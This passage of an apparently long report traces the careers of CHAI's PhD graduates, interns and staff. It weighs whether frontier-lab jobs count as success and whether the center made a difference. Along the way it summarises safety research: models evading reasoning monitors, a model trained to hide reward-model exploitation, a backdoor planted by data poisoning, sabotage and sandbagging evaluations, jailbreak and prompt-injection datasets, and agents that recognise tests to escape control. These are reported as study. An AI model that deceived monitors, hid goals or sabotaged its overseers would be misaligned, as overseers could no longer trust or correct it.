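| Andrea Bajcsy | Until 2022 or 2023 | Professor, Carnegie Mellon | Professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Paria Rashidinejad | Until 2022 or 2023 | Postdoc, Berkeley | Postdoc, Berkeley |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | FAR AI | Founder, FAR AI |
| Lawrence Chan | Until 2023 | Redwood Research | METR |
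| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Scott Emmons | Not given | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Daniel Filan | Not given | Not known | Research manager, MATS |

### How far to trust the list

Sources from 2026 confirm only a few of these jobs. A profile on FAR AI's website gives Rohin Shah's title as team lead, while CHAI still calls him a research scientist. Hendrycks was still writing for the Center for AI Safety in September 2026, when he co-wrote *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). For most of the others, the only evidence is CHAI's undated list.

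Some entries are clearly out of date. Kurutach has probably left Cruise, since General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Hadfield-Menell is listed as due to start at MIT in July 2021. Shah's entry lists just over 600 subscribers to his newsletter, but Russell had reported more than 1,700 by September 2020. Chan and Filan are still listed as PhD students, so the list doesn't show whether either finished.

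The progress reports also contain mistakes. In 2022 Russell wrote that six students had completed PhDs and taken jobs, but the correct number was five. The sixth person, whom he listed as going to Oregon State University, was Karthika Mohan, who had been a postdoc at the center and had earned her PhD at UCLA.

A list of alumni could also make the center look more successful than it was by leaving out people who quit the field. Russell's count of about 25 PhD students in September 2020 allows a rough check. The table and CHAI's list of current students together name 21 people who were probably among them, so only a few seem to be missing.

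### Correcting the count

At least three of the people CHAI still lists as current students have worked at frontier labs. Micah Carroll has published research from OpenAI, Erik Jenner from Google DeepMind and Johannes Treutlein from Anthropic. It is unclear whether these three have finished their degrees, or what two other listed students, Cassidy Laidlaw and Rachel Freedman, are doing now.

The count also depends on who was really the center's student. A strict definition might require that one of the center's own faculty supervised the student, and that most of the PhD came after the center opened. Hendrycks fails the first condition, because his supervisors were affiliates. Sadigh and Fisac fail the second. Sadigh came from another Berkeley laboratory and got to know the center through a collaboration with Dragan. (Gilbert stays in, although CHAI doesn't name his supervisor.)

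| Way of counting | Frontier labs | Safety organizations | Professors | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI's list of alumni | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| With Bajcsy and Rashidinejad | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| With Carroll, Jenner and Treutlein too | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 21 |
| The same 21, strict definition | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 18 |

Milli is under "elsewhere" because Milli's group at Meta studies the social effects of AI. Counting all of Meta as a frontier lab would move Milli to the frontier-lab category.

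The share working at frontier labs or safety organizations stays between 56% and 67% in every row. The strict definition has a larger effect on the group's individual achievements than on this share, because it excludes Hendrycks, who has had more public influence than almost anyone else in the table.

A loose definition of the center's alumni has no obvious limit. In 2020 Russell described his list of leading alumni as students who had received significant training "from CHAI or CHAI PIs", meaning its faculty. Abbeel alone has supervised dozens of PhD students in robotics and machine learning. One of them, Aravind Srinivas, co-founded the AI search company Perplexity, and the center's 2022 publication list includes a paper he wrote with Abbeel. A loose enough definition would therefore include Perplexity, although it would be wrong to call the company a result of the center.

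### Google DeepMind

Shah has the most senior safety job at an AI lab of any of the center's graduates. At Berkeley he was known for the Alignment Newsletter, which researchers used to keep up with a field whose work was scattered across blogs, preprints and conferences. By September 2020 it had published summaries of almost 1,500 technical papers and had a team of 12 and a Mandarin edition.

The other was a way to learn what people want without watching them do anything. Suppose a robot enters a room where people have lived for years and finds a fragile vase intact in the middle of the floor. If they hadn't cared about the vase, someone would probably have knocked it over by now. So the robot can infer, without being told, that it should walk around the vase. Shah, Dragan, Abbeel and two students turned this idea into an algorithm in 2019, and it became the subject of Shah's dissertation.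 The algorithm treats the state of the world as evidence about preferences, just as inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence.

His team's work at Google DeepMind looks quite different. In 2025 Shah and many colleagues, including Emmons and Dragan, published its overall approach to the risks of advanced AI, which includes two defenses against a model with bad goals. First, developers try to train the model well, using AI systems to help people judge work too hard for them to check alone. Then they monitor the model and restrict its access, so that it can do little harm if the training failed. The second defense doesn't depend on the model having any reason to defer to people, so it is closer to what Carey wanted than to the off-switch game.

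Emmons, Jenner and Shah worked together that year on a study of monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of bad intentions. A model could evade this check by writing innocent-looking reasoning instead. The researchers found that this was hard when the harmful task was too difficult for the model to do without writing out its real reasoning. Models could still learn to fool the monitor, but they needed a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people. The finding is reassuring only while models need to write out their reasoning for such tasks.

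Shah told Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that AI systems could end up with catastrophically wrong goals. But he rejected the common view that they will unless people make a massive effort, saying he sees no compelling argument for it. *rohin shah on agi safety*, a forum post with the transcript, shows that his team usually plans three months to five years ahead and doesn't try to solve every problem that a much more capable system might pose.

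Dennis also works at Google DeepMind, but not mainly on safety. He was a lead author on Genie, a 2024 model that turns a single image into a simple video game. The project follows from his PhD work on generating training environments and could help researchers train more capable agents. The other seven people in the lab column have published safety research since joining.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

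At Berkeley, Toyer and Watkins studied attacks on language models by building an online game called Tensor Trust. Players wrote instructions to protect a fake bank account and tried to trick other players' chatbots into granting access. They produced more than 100,000 attacks, which the researchers released as data.

They also helped the center's intern Alexandra Souly create StrongREJECT, a test of jailbreaks. Earlier tests often counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model didn't refuse, even if its answer was useless. StrongREJECT scores whether the answer would help someone do harm. OpenAI used it to test its o1 model and published the results in 2024. This is a documented case of a frontier lab using work by the center's students, though for testing a model rather than training it.

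Toyer then joined OpenAI's model safety team and co-wrote its work on "deliberative alignment", a method that teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI used the method for its o-series models. Toyer was one of about fifteen co-authors, so his share of the credit may be small, but he had a part in how a lab trained a deployed model. Nobody has shown that any of the center's papers on assistance games influenced the training of a deployed model.

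Watkins co-wrote a study of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can retrain such a model, so before the release she and her colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Their version was weaker than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. They wrote that this result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

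At Anthropic, Treutlein was one of two lead authors on a study of hidden goals. The company trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who hadn't been told what was wrong with the model then tried to find out. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. The study addresses the same problem as the center's work on flawed rewards. Its results also suggest that auditors outside a company may miss things that insiders with full access can find.

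### The organizations outside the labs

Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, in 2022. It is best known for a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Unlike the pause letter two months earlier, the statement asked for very little, which is probably why the companies' leaders could sign it. The statement made the risk much harder to dismiss as a fringe concern.

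The organization has also built benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions made with Scale AI after models had reached high scores on MMLU. It gives other safety researchers free computing power. Its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. This is a substantial record, but Hendrycks and his staff deserve most of the credit, and the center has a weak case for counting him among its alumni.

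The center can claim more credit for FAR AI. Gleave co-founded the nonprofit while he was still a student at the center, and its early work on Go grew directly out of his PhD. FAR AI has since tested commercial models too, and in 2023 Kellin Pelrine and colleagues there showed that fine-tuning GPT-4 on as few as 15 harmful examples, or 100 harmless ones, could remove its core safeguards. FAR AI also runs workshops and helped organize a meeting in October 2023 at which Western and Chinese scientists, including Russell, discussed extreme risks from AI. Gates, who interviewed AI researchers about those risks during a postdoc at Stanford, now runs FAR AI's community work.

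METR, where Chan works, measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. Chan co-authored its most influential study, which compared AI agents with people on software tasks. The length of task that the best agents could complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. People on every side of the argument about AI progress now use this figure. Chan, Richard Ngo and Sören Mindermann had also written a general account of the alignment problem, which the center listed among its publications in 2023.

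Filan works at MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. He also started the AXRP podcast at Berkeley in December 2020. Its first three guests were Critch, Shah and Gleave, but later ones came from across the field. Each episode goes through a guest's research in detail, which helps people who want to understand a paper and have nobody to ask.

These organizations do little work on assistance games. Their founders and staff took other things from the center, such as an interest in how systems fail under attack and contacts in the field. That fits Open Philanthropy's hopes for the grant better than Russell's.

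### The professors

Graduates who become professors can extend a center's influence by training their own students. Hadfield-Menell, at MIT, has stayed closest to the center's original subject. He was the senior author of Siththaranjan and Laidlaw's paper on raters who disagree. His student Stephen Casper led a 2023 review of the problems with RLHF, which has become a standard reference. In 2020 Russell wrote that, as far as he knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired after a job talk on misaligned AI.

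Fisac and Sadigh mainly work on robots that share space with people, and Bajcsy's research is in the same area. Russell classified 12 of Fisac's 21 papers since July 2016, and 33 of Sadigh's 44, as directly related to the center's goals. These counts are generous, since one of his examples for Sadigh concerns traffic jams on roads shared by human-driven and self-driving cars, a useful topic but only distantly related to losing control of a superhuman machine.

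Two students of Berkeley graduates have since come to the center themselves. Erdem Biyik did a PhD under Sadigh at Stanford, then a postdoc with Russell and Dragan, and became a professor at the University of Southern California. Julian Yocum worked with Hadfield-Menell as a student at MIT and joined the center for a PhD in 2024. Two is not many after ten years, but academic generations are long, and Hadfield-Menell's first PhD students have only recently become senior enough to supervise anyone.

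### The faculty who moved to industry

Two of the center's founding faculty have taken senior jobs in industry, and CHAI's entries for them mention neither move. In early 2024 Dragan became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She told TechCrunch at the time that her organization wanted models to understand human preferences better and to know what they don't know. Those are the center's two oldest themes. She and Shah had written papers together at Berkeley and now work on safety at the same company. Any influence the center has on Google probably comes more through the two of them than through any published theorem.

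Abbeel co-founded the robotics company Covariant in 2017, and Amazon hired him and his co-founders in August 2024. In December 2025 Amazon put him in charge of its research on frontier models, where his job is to make the models more capable. The center was founded out of concern about this kind of work, but Abbeel was always a roboticist first and never gave the center much of his time.

These moves also hurt the center. Dragan supervised or co-supervised many of its best-known students, and a professor running a large team at a company can't train as many. This may be one reason CHAI lists so few recent arrivals.

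### Is a job at a frontier lab a success?

Whether these careers count as a success for the center depends partly on whose aims one uses. A former student doing safety research at OpenAI is what Open Philanthropy hoped for. Russell has less reason to be pleased, because some of his former students now work on the safety of the kind of system he thinks people shouldn't be building.

The best argument for working inside a company is that safety methods do nothing until somebody uses them. Shah told Wiblin that getting a method used is hard because a company has to produce one set of model weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and a change meant to improve safety can make it harder to meet the others in ways nobody foresaw. A professor who publishes a better training penalty never sees those side effects. Somebody inside has to find and fix them, or the company will leave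 the method out. But insiders can still be in a weak position, because safety is only one of the hundred constraints.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio made the opposite case to lab employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the companies' usual defense that someone worse would get there first. He also wrote that he had played down the risks for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and that he suspects others are doing the same.

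Bengio conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and he said he wasn't judging those who stay. He also has an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. He runs LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter invites readers to join efforts like it. Canada and Germany had just promised LawZero more than $200 million, so people who leave now have somewhere to go, and more choices than Shah had in 2020.

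Benton took a middle course, moving from Anthropic to METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he explains that he moved because he thinks competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that good intentions inside one company can't fix this. An outside evaluator can criticize any company but usually needs that company's permission to see anything important, and Treutlein's experiment shows how much that permission can matter.

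The two sides disagree most about how a safety team's work affects the rest of the company. Watkins's study of gpt-oss is a good test because it fits both accounts. It checked for a real danger before OpenAI took the irreversible step of releasing the model, and if the model had been dangerous, OpenAI would have known in time. It also helped OpenAI release the model. If most safety research is like this, its value depends on whether a company would have held back a release after a bad result.

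A company can replace a single safety researcher who resigns, perhaps with someone who cares less about safety, but it may have to slow down or explain itself if most of a team leaves at once. Bengio's advice is therefore stronger as a call for researchers to act together than as career advice to any one of them.

The resignations in the autumn of 2026 show that many insiders share his worries. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, the area Shah heads, and warned of "immense harm" within five years (Hindustan Times, *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’*, 2026). His colleague Bilal Chughtai resigned too, fearing that AI was advancing faster than research on how to align it (Kanchwala, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, 2026). David Robinson, who had led the OpenAI safety team's work on transparency, quit and argued that labs should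 be run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). None of them is on CHAI's list of PhD alumni. Resignations are also a biased sample, because the press rarely covers researchers who prevent a bad decision and stay.

People who stay at a company can also speak out. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a warning about extinction, and important staff who were still there publicly agreed that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In an interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon gave a bleaker picture of the mood inside, describing people who had accepted the race as inevitable and just tried to do their own part safely.

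Shah and Dragan also spoke out that month, in one of the first essays for Google's new DeepMind Institute, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story. They argued that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a worrying decline in how much of its reasoning people could follow, that competition weakens companies' incentive to fix this, and that regulation could help. They also thought companies could keep building more capable models if they designed them to stay transparent. Shah and Dragan know the subject well and their argument is serious, but it criticizes a rival's product and their employer published it. Publicly criticizing Gemini, Google's own model, would be a harder test of their independence.

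A lab job alone is therefore poor evidence that the center succeeded. Dennis and Abbeel have such jobs and work mainly on making AI more capable. The evidence is better for people like Toyer and Shah, who have worked on how a company trains or monitors its models. A company decision that one of them changed would be stronger evidence, but companies rarely publish those, so outsiders may not see the most important part of the center's record.

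## Where the interns and postdocs went

The center has had about four times as many interns as PhD graduates. An internship takes three or four months and a PhD usually takes five years or more, but a few of the former interns now have more influence on AI safety than most of the PhD graduates.

### How the internship works

The center ran its first program in the summer of 2017, jointly with MIRI. Applicants had to send a one- or two-page research proposal, and the organizers warned them that supervisors would guide their research but not teach them the material. Most places were meant for people who had a PhD or were working towards one, though exceptional undergraduates could also apply.

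People without a project of their own can now get an internship more easily. *CHAI internship applications are open due Nov 13*, which announced the 2023 round, asked for a background in mathematics and computer science but not for research experience. Applicants could send either a proposal or a cover letter about their interests. Staff first looked at grades, experience and motivation, then set an online programming test. Mentors could interview applicants who passed and make them offers, usually with a project already in mind. Applicants needed an offer from a mentor to get a place and could choose if they received several.

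Interns stay for 12 to 16 weeks and earn $5,000 a month at Berkeley or $3,500 a month remotely, the same rates in 2026 as in 2023. A 16-week stay at Berkeley costs about $18,500 in pay. Open Philanthropy pays for the interns through BERI. CHAI doesn't publish how many interns it takes, but Open Philanthropy's original grant of $500,000 over two years could cover at most about 13 such stays a year, and the $1,050,000 that Longterm Wiki records after the 2025 increase could cover about 28. Including software and computing costs lowers both numbers.

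Most mentors are PhD students and postdocs. *Progress Report 2020* (Russell, 2020) told donors that mentors consistently found the experience useful for learning to manage people and for advancing their own research. CHAI's latest mentor list gives a total of seven but names ten, few of whom mention assistance games. Their interests include interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), recommender systems, fairness in healthcare and tools for scientific research. So an intern today might spend the whole summer on something only loosely connected to the center's founding idea, or even to AI safety.

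Interns usually aim to produce a paper. CHAI (2020) told applicants that a project might lead to a workshop or conference paper, and *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, an AI-written job-board summary, says most lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author. Workshop papers are shorter than conference papers and easier to get accepted, but they give a newcomer something to show a PhD program or an employer. Interns also attend the center's weekly seminars and its annual workshop.

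The center has a separate internship for people interested in policy. CHAI (2024) described the work as turning policy goals into technical requirements, and technical concerns into policy. One recent intern has been building an AI policy tracker with Mark Nitzberg, the executive director.

### Papers that began as internships

Interns did much of the work on some of the center's best research. Readers can use the biographies on CHAI's staff list to match several papers with the projects they came from.

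| Subject of the paper | Interns | Worked with |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring preferences from the state of a room | Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Jordan Alexander | Rohin Shah |
| What feedback can never reveal about a reward | Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | Adam Gleave |
| RLHF when raters can't see everything | Leon Lang | Erik Jenner, Scott Emmons |
| StrongREJECT, the test of jailbreaks | Alexandra Souly, Qingyuan Lu | Sam Toyer, Scott Emmons, Olivia Watkins |
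| The off-switch game when the machine knows more | Andrew Garber | Scott Emmons |
| AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant | Lukas Berglund | Cassidy Laidlaw |
| Knowing when to yield control to an expert | Mohamad Danesh | Khanh Nguyen |

An intern was the first author of at least four of these seven papers. The center also deserves more credit for the paper in the second row than the affiliations given by Skalse (Oxford) and Farrugia-Roberts (Melbourne) suggest. Farrugia-Roberts came to the center in 2021 to study that paper's question with Skalse and Gleave, who was then one of the center's PhD students.

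Projects often changed. Souly came to build a benchmark for value learning, but the paper she wrote with Toyer was about jailbreaks. Smaller projects also succeeded. Oliver Daniels-Koch and Rachel Freedman studied how to learn a reward from several people with different areas of expertise. According to Russell, their paper won an award at a NeurIPS safety workshop in 2022.

These papers are the strongest evidence that the internship was worthwhile. Many things shape a career, but Garber's paper extends the center's own theory and has Russell as a co-author, so it probably would not have existed without the center.

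### Counting the interns

CHAI's list has 60 names under "Former Interns" and 13 under "Interns". Pavel Czempin is in both groups, so the list covers 72 people. Some of the people under "Interns" left long ago. Souly, for example, is still listed as a master's student.

The list also omits at least five interns. CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (January 2019) named nine people from the first two cohorts, but four are missing from both groups: Aaron Tucker, James Drain, Jordan Alexander and Steven Wang. Michelle Li, now a PhD student at the center, is missing too, although her own entry mentions the internship. Adding them gives 77 known interns, and there were probably more.

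"Intern" is also a loose term. The staff list includes Skalse and Oliver Richardson as former interns, but CHAI (2022) called them "collaborators", and both were doctoral students elsewhere. Jess Riedel, a physicist who already had a PhD, came as a visiting scholar.

The next table gives the latest known job or degree program of 21 former interns, whereas most biographies describe people as they were when they arrived.

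| Destination | Former interns | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Erik Jenner, David Lindner, Neel Nanda, Matthew Rahtz and Alex Turner (Google DeepMind), Jun Shern Chan (OpenAI), Johannes Treutlein (Anthropic) | 7 |
| Safety organization | Beth Barnes and Joe Benton (METR), Chris Cundy (FAR AI), Henry Papadatos (SaferAI) | 4 |
| Government | Alexandra Souly (UK AI Security Institute), Michael Chen (California) | 2 |
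| Academia | Stephen Casper (MIT), Pavel Czempin (Southern California), Lauro Langosco (Cambridge), Michelle Li and Julian Yocum (Berkeley), Sören Mindermann (Mila, in Montreal), Joar Skalse (Oxford), Steven Wang (ETH Zurich) | 8 |
| Other | None | 0 |

Only the METR jobs are confirmed as of 2026. Most of the other entries come from research published in 2025 or earlier, or from CHAI's undated list, so some of these people have probably moved. Langosco, Skalse and Wang in particular may well have left the universities in the table.

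Former intern Michael Chen's current job is unclear. METR's *Michael Chen* page lists a member of its policy staff, while MATS's page of the same name describes an adviser on AI risk to California's emergency services office. Both pages probably refer to the former intern, but neither mentions the center.

The 21 people are 27% of the known interns and far from a random sample. Researchers who publish and people who run organizations are easier to find than those who became software engineers or traders, which is probably why the "other" row is empty. Rafael Albert, for instance, planned to go from the center to an internship at the trading firm Jane Street.

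Thirteen people in the table, or 17% of all 77, went to labs, safety organizations or government. If all 56 people missing from the table did the same, the share would be 90%, so the true figure could be almost anywhere between the two. Some recent interns are still undergraduates. For comparison, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says about 80% of that program's alumni work directly on AI safety or security. CHAI has published no such figure for its interns.

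### Interns who came back

Jenner, Treutlein, Yocum and Li all returned to the center for a PhD. They are four of the 20 PhD students on CHAI's list, and two of them are among the three who started in 2024.

Jenner had worked with Gleave on making learned reward functions easier to interpret. Treutlein had investigated with Michael Dennis and Jakob Foerster whether sending messages without penalty could help AI agents coordinate with partners they had never met. Yocum had studied how language-model agents negotiate and make contracts in worlds such as Minecraft, and he now mentors interns himself. Li spent two years at Waymo working on reward learning and simulation for self-driving cars before starting her PhD.

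The center's internship lets a professor see how a prospective PhD student does research before committing to five years of supervision, and lets the student find out whether they like the center. Krasheninnikov interned three times, though he isn't among the center's PhD students.

### Careers that continued the project

Turner's work at the center led fairly directly to his later theorem about power. As an intern in 2018 he was looking for a way to stop a machine from causing side effects that its designer had forgotten to forbid. His method, attainable utility preservation, scores an action by

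R(s, a) − λ · average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

R is the reward for the task. Each Qᵢ measures how well the machine could pursue some other goal i after taking the action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a robot earns 1 for crossing a room by the shortest path, but breaks a vase on the way. Breaking the vase lowers its ability to achieve one of two other goals by 0.6 and doesn't affect the other, so the average change is 0.3. If λ is 2, the shortest path scores 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. A detour that earns 0.9 and changes neither ability scores 0.9, so the robot walks around the vase without the designer having to mention vases.

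The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages the robot from acquiring more power than it needs. Turner later defined power, likewise, as an average of what an agent could achieve across many goals. He returned to the center as a research fellow from 2022 to 2023, studying how training produces values in a network, and then joined Google DeepMind.

Lindner's project extended Shah's work on inferring preferences from the state of a room. The original algorithm worked only in small, simple environments, and Lindner helped develop a version for simulated robots. He then did a PhD at ETH Zurich and joined Google DeepMind, where Shah heads AGI safety. In 2024 Lindner and Rahtz, another former intern, worked with Shah and Anca Dragan on the company's first broad set of tests for dangerous abilities. The tests covered persuasion, hacking, self-copying and reasoning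 about oneself. The researchers found no strong dangerous abilities in the Gemini models of the time, but saw early warning signs.

Skalse kept working on the theory of reward functions at Oxford. He also pursued the provable safety that Russell hoped for, and in 2024 he was one of two lead authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with Russell and Yoshua Bengio among the co-authors. The paper proposes adding three parts to AI systems: a model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will keep to those outcomes. The proposal has the same weakness as the off-switch theorem, because the proof is only as good as the model and the statement it relies on.

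Souly joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and continued to study how people can make them misbehave. In 2025 she was first author of a study with researchers at Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted a hidden trigger in models by slipping documents into the training data. About 250 documents were enough whether a model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion, even though the larger models trained on far more text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so it is uncertain whether more harmful behavior would be as easy to plant.

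Papadatos came to CHAI to look for failures in RLHF, with Freedman as his mentor. They wrote a paper on flattery, for which they looked inside a reward model for signs that it was rewarding flattery and then subtracted a penalty from the reward. He later helped lead SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades AI companies on how they manage risk. That job is about policy rather than reward models, but he was already co-writing a newsletter on AI governance when he arrived at CHAI.

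### Careers that went elsewhere

Barnes is probably the most influential former intern, though her later work has little to do with her internship project. In 2017 she implemented algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning and inverse reward design and proved some of their properties. She then worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning, and at OpenAI on ways to supervise models and check them before release. She later founded METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

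METR's *Beth Barnes* still lists Barnes as chief executive. But according to PulseAugur's *METR names Emma Abele as new Executive Director*, a machine-written news summary, Abele now leads the organization and Barnes is head of research.

Nanda worked with Daniel Filan on whether the neurons in a network fall into clusters, with strong connections inside each cluster and weak ones between them. A network that divides neatly would be easier to understand, because researchers could study one cluster at a time. Casper and Shlomi Hod worked with Filan on related questions.

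Nanda stayed in interpretability but became known for a different approach. After the internship he worked at Anthropic, and by 2025 he led a Google DeepMind team that tries to reverse-engineer networks. In a well-known 2023 paper, he and his co-authors analyzed a tiny network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. They found that it converts numbers into rotations and combines them using trigonometry. Nanda already wanted to understand how networks work internally when he came to the center, and he had spent the previous year at other safety groups, including DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

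Casper moved from interpretability to the review of RLHF's problems that he led at MIT.

Langosco was already studying how a trained system can competently pursue the wrong goal. The best-known example comes from a paper he led in 2022. An agent learned to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The center can claim little of the credit, because none of his co-authors was on its faculty, though one, David Krueger, is an affiliate.

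At the center, Benton worked on getting agents to ask for information when they need it. He then did a PhD in statistics at Oxford and joined Anthropic. There he led a 2024 study of whether models could sabotage the people overseeing them, for instance by hiding their abilities during tests or steering a user towards a bad decision. He and his colleagues concluded that modest precautions were enough for the models of the time, but more capable ones would need stronger measures. He moved to METR in 2026.

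### What a few months can explain

A few months as an intern at Berkeley can't account for skills that took years to learn. Lindner and Benton both completed PhDs elsewhere before taking the jobs they are known for, and Barnes had worked at two labs before she founded METR.

The program also looks more effective than it is because mentors pick people who already have good grades, can program well and want to work on safety. CHAI has recruited such people partly through LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, where its assistant director posted *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15* (martinfukui, 2019). The assistant director wrote that the center also relied on word of mouth.

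The center's most plausible contribution was introducing interns to people who could help their careers. Casper's PhD adviser and Lindner's eventual head of department both came from the center, and Cundy later joined the organization Gleave had founded. The field was small in 2017, and a newcomer without connections could have struggled to meet anyone who worked on safety full-time. An intern who impresses a mentor also leaves with a reference from somebody employers know. This doesn't prove that the internship got anyone a job, since these people could have met at a conference or through an interest in the same problem.

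An internship of a few months can also change what someone thinks is worth working on. Rahtz, who interned in 2018, said he was leaving with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable". CHAI chose to print that testimonial, so it doesn't show how common the experience was.

Some former interns now mentor newcomers, passing on some of what they learned. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* lists at least seven of them among the program's mentors: Nanda, Turner, Lindner, Casper, Benton, Jenner and Richardson. Chen is an eighth if he is the same Chen who interned at CHAI. MATS takes many more people than CHAI does, so these mentors may have introduced more newcomers to the field than the center's own internship has. MATS deserves much of the credit because it recruits and pays the newcomers.

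### Postdocs and staff

Postdocs have usually stayed longer than interns, but they arrive with a PhD and an established line of research. Karthika Mohan, who studies cause and effect, was at the center from 2017 to 2021 and then became a professor at Oregon State University. Erdem Biyik, who continued the work on robots that learn from feedback, stayed for about a year before becoming a professor.

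CHAI still lists Michael Cohen and Ben Plaut as research fellows. Cohen studies when an agent that plans far ahead would try to escape human control to control its own reward. In 2024 he, Russell, Bengio and two legal scholars argued in *Science* that governments should forbid companies from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind. They wrote that testing wouldn't make these agents safe, because such an agent could recognize a test and behave well until it was over. Cohen began this research at Oxford and worked at CHAI on turning it into a proposal for regulation.

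Plaut tries to train systems to notice when a situation is unfamiliar and then act cautiously or ask for help. He also supervises interns, including one who worked on learning in settings where some mistakes can't be undone.

Among the staff, Andrew Critch is chief executive of Encultured AI and supports BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two organizations that fund or assist safety research. Cody Wild, a research engineer, left for Google in 2021. Caroline Jeanmaire, who had managed the center's partnerships, left the same year and began a doctorate in public policy at Oxford.

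Rosie Campbell, an early assistant director, went to OpenAI and is now managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. The center has done little work on that question, and in its theory the machine has no preferences of its own.

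## What would have happened without the center

Some of these students and interns would have worked on AI safety anyway, and some of the center's papers would have been published under a different affiliation. The center's contribution is the difference between its record and what would have happened if Open Philanthropy had turned Russell down in 2016. He would still have been a famous professor with a research group and a few small grants. Abbeel, Dragan and Griffiths would still have worked at Berkeley, as they did before the center opened, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind would still have developed RLHF. But there would have been no center for PhD applicants to mention, and none of its seminars, workshops, internships or funding of about $1.1 million a year.

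### Would anyone else have paid?

Open Philanthropy had discussed a grant with Russell several times, but it started planning a center with him only after making AI risk a major priority for 2016. It knew of no other donor likely to give as much, and later giving suggests it was right. According to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy had given the center more than $17.1 million by June 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund just under $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds a little more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy gave about 95% of that total.

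Other donors may have stayed away because Open Philanthropy was already funding the center. A writer called Larks compared AI safety charities every December on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (December 2017), Larks thought the center's research was good and its team promising, but gave it nothing because it apparently had enough money. If Open Philanthropy had refused to fund it, some donors like Larks would have given money, but they could hardly have replaced $1.1 million a year.

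A National Science Foundation grant could have replaced most of the launch grant. Russell had applied for one worth 63% to 90% as much per year, but he probably didn't get it, since the center still relied mainly on gifts in 2020. Without either grant, he would have had about $150,000 a year from the Leverhulme Trust and what was left of two smaller awards. That might have supported a few students, but not a staff, an internship program and an annual workshop as well.

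Money for AI safety was easier to find later. In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $1 million to one professor's group, David Krueger's at Cambridge, and by then Russell was much better known. A refusal to fund the center in 2016 would therefore probably have delayed a well-funded safety group at Berkeley by about five years rather than prevented it. The delay would still have mattered, because every former PhD student whose starting date is known had begun by 2019.

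By 2021 the center had more money than it could quickly spend. According to figures Larks collected, it spent $2 million in 2019, $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021. It then had about $11 million in cash and pledges, enough for roughly six years at the rate it planned for 2022. The pandemic explains some of the underspending. Still, the launch grant probably made a much bigger difference than the 2021 grant did in its first few years.

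### Which papers depended on the center?

The center's best-known ideas depended on it least. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell published the founding paper on assistance games in June 2016, before the center launched. According to Timelines, the first version of "The Off-Switch Game", by the same four people, appeared on November 24, less than three months after the launch, when the center had not yet held a workshop or hired a research scientist. Both papers would almost certainly have been written without the center.

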